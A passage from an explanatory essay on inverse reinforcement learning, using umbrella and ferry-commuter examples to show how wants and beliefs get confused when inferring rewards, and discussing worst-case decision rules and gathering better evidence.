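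*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a more encouraging result by assuming that a single reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behavior in every environment. Under this assumption, a policy based on the learned reward does about as well in a new environment as the demonstrator would, apart from the usual estimation error. The assumption covers people who are slightly mistaken about the goal of a task and people who choose more or less noisily than the analyst thinks.

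It doesn't cover Omar, however. If the true chance of rain is 40% and the analyst assumes that Omar knows this, his choices on ordinary mornings imply that a soaking lowers his reward by 10. His choices when he can see the rain imply that it lowers his reward by 5. No single reward explains both sets of choices, and an analyst who has seen only ordinary mornings has no reason to suspect a problem.

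### A better fit from a worse model

When models of the demonstrator differ about what the demonstrator knew, we can't choose between them by testing how well they predict. The test can even favor the worse model.

The analyst who assumed that the ferry commuter always knows whether the ferry is running fitted the frequencies of 31% and 87% exactly. Suppose a second analyst has the same record and knows about the red flag, but thinks the flag is right 80% of the time instead of 90%, and that the commuter thinks so too. No preferences make this model fit exactly. Its closest fit is about 37% on cancelled mornings and 84% on the others, so it also predicts new batches of mornings worse than the first analyst's model does.

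If the harbor office introduces a flag that is always right, the first analyst still predicts 31% on cancelled mornings, although the true figure falls to 5%. The second analyst, who inferred very strong preferences, predicts almost 0%, which is much closer. The second analyst's model was nearly right about the commuter's information, but the data from mornings before the change did not favor it over the first analyst's model.

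Holding back part of the record for testing doesn't help if the commuter had the same kind of information throughout. The analyst needs to test the models on occasions when the commuter had different information, and the record often lacks these.

### Acting on every reward that fits

An analyst may not need to choose one explanation. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and treat it as the true one. They propose keeping all the rewards that fit and choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. They call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task, because it measures how much the analyst could still lose by not knowing more.

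The ambiguity between wants and beliefs sometimes makes no difference to a decision. The helper who packs the umbrella knows that $pL = 4$. The demonstrator's believed probability of rain, $p$, is at most 1, so the loss from a soaking, $L$, must be at least 4. If rain is certain and packing the umbrella means a loss of 3, the helper should pack it, even though the helper still can't tell which values of $p$ and $L$ are correct.

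If the umbrella costs 7, the explanations lead to different decisions. When the helper knows only that the owner is Clara or Omar, always packing it risks a loss of 2 and never packing it risks a loss of 3. Packing it with a probability of 60% reduces the worst-case expected loss to 1.2, the lowest any rule can achieve.

For policies that affect many people, *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues) shows how to calculate the full range of average welfare effects that fit the data. If the whole range is above zero, a government can adopt the policy without knowing which explanation is right. If the range includes zero, the data don't show whether the policy helps or harms.

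One weakness of this approach is that implausible explanations can dominate the decision. Suppose the helper also allows for an owner who gives rain a 1% chance and puts the loss at 400, and the umbrella is so heavy that carrying it lowers the owner's reward by 100. Leaving it at home could make the owner 300 worse off, while packing it could make the owner at most 96 worse off, so under the rule the helper packs it 76% of the time. Without an upper limit on the loss, the helper always packs it. The helper can avoid this by excluding extreme beliefs, but that is an identifying assumption, and the owner's choices don't determine which beliefs to exclude.

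The other weakness is that the set contains only explanations the analyst thought to include. If the true chance of rain is 40% and the analyst assumes the owner's beliefs are correct, only a loss of 10 fits, and the calculated uninformativeness is zero. Yet if the owner is Omar, packing the umbrella that costs 7 still makes him worse off by 2. Lazzati and Metelli's measure therefore reflects the ambiguity between wants and beliefs only if the analyst varies the beliefs along with the reward.

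The set of possible rewards is too wide to guide action when even the best choice could do more harm than the analyst can accept, or more than some available alternative. In the extreme case where the set contains both a reward and its reverse, the worst-case loss can be at least half of what is at stake, by the regret bound described earlier. Lazzati and Metelli conclude that the analyst must then collect more evidence or settle for a weaker guarantee.

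More evidence of the same kind won't shrink the set of possible explanations, just as more comparisons from the same evaluator leave the null space unchanged, but the right kind of evidence can shrink it quickly. Suppose the helper starts with even odds on Clara and Omar. If the owner sees the rain and takes the umbrella that costs 7, the odds become 8 to 1 in favor of Clara. If the owner sees the rain and leaves the umbrella, they become about 19 to 1 in favor of Omar. *Supervised Reward Inference* recommends another source of evidence, behavior on tasks whose rewards the analyst already knows.

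Sometimes the helper doesn't need to resolve the ambiguity. Suppose it tells the owner that it is certain to rain and lets them choose. Clara then wrongly leaves the umbrella 5% of the time and Omar wrongly takes it 12% of the time, so the average loss is 0.14 for Clara and 0.24 for Omar. Both are far below the 1.2 that the helper risks by deciding for them. This works only if the owner can be reached, believes the forecast and has time to act on it. If the owner can't be reached, the helper has to make the choice with the smallest worst-case loss or judge which beliefs are plausible.
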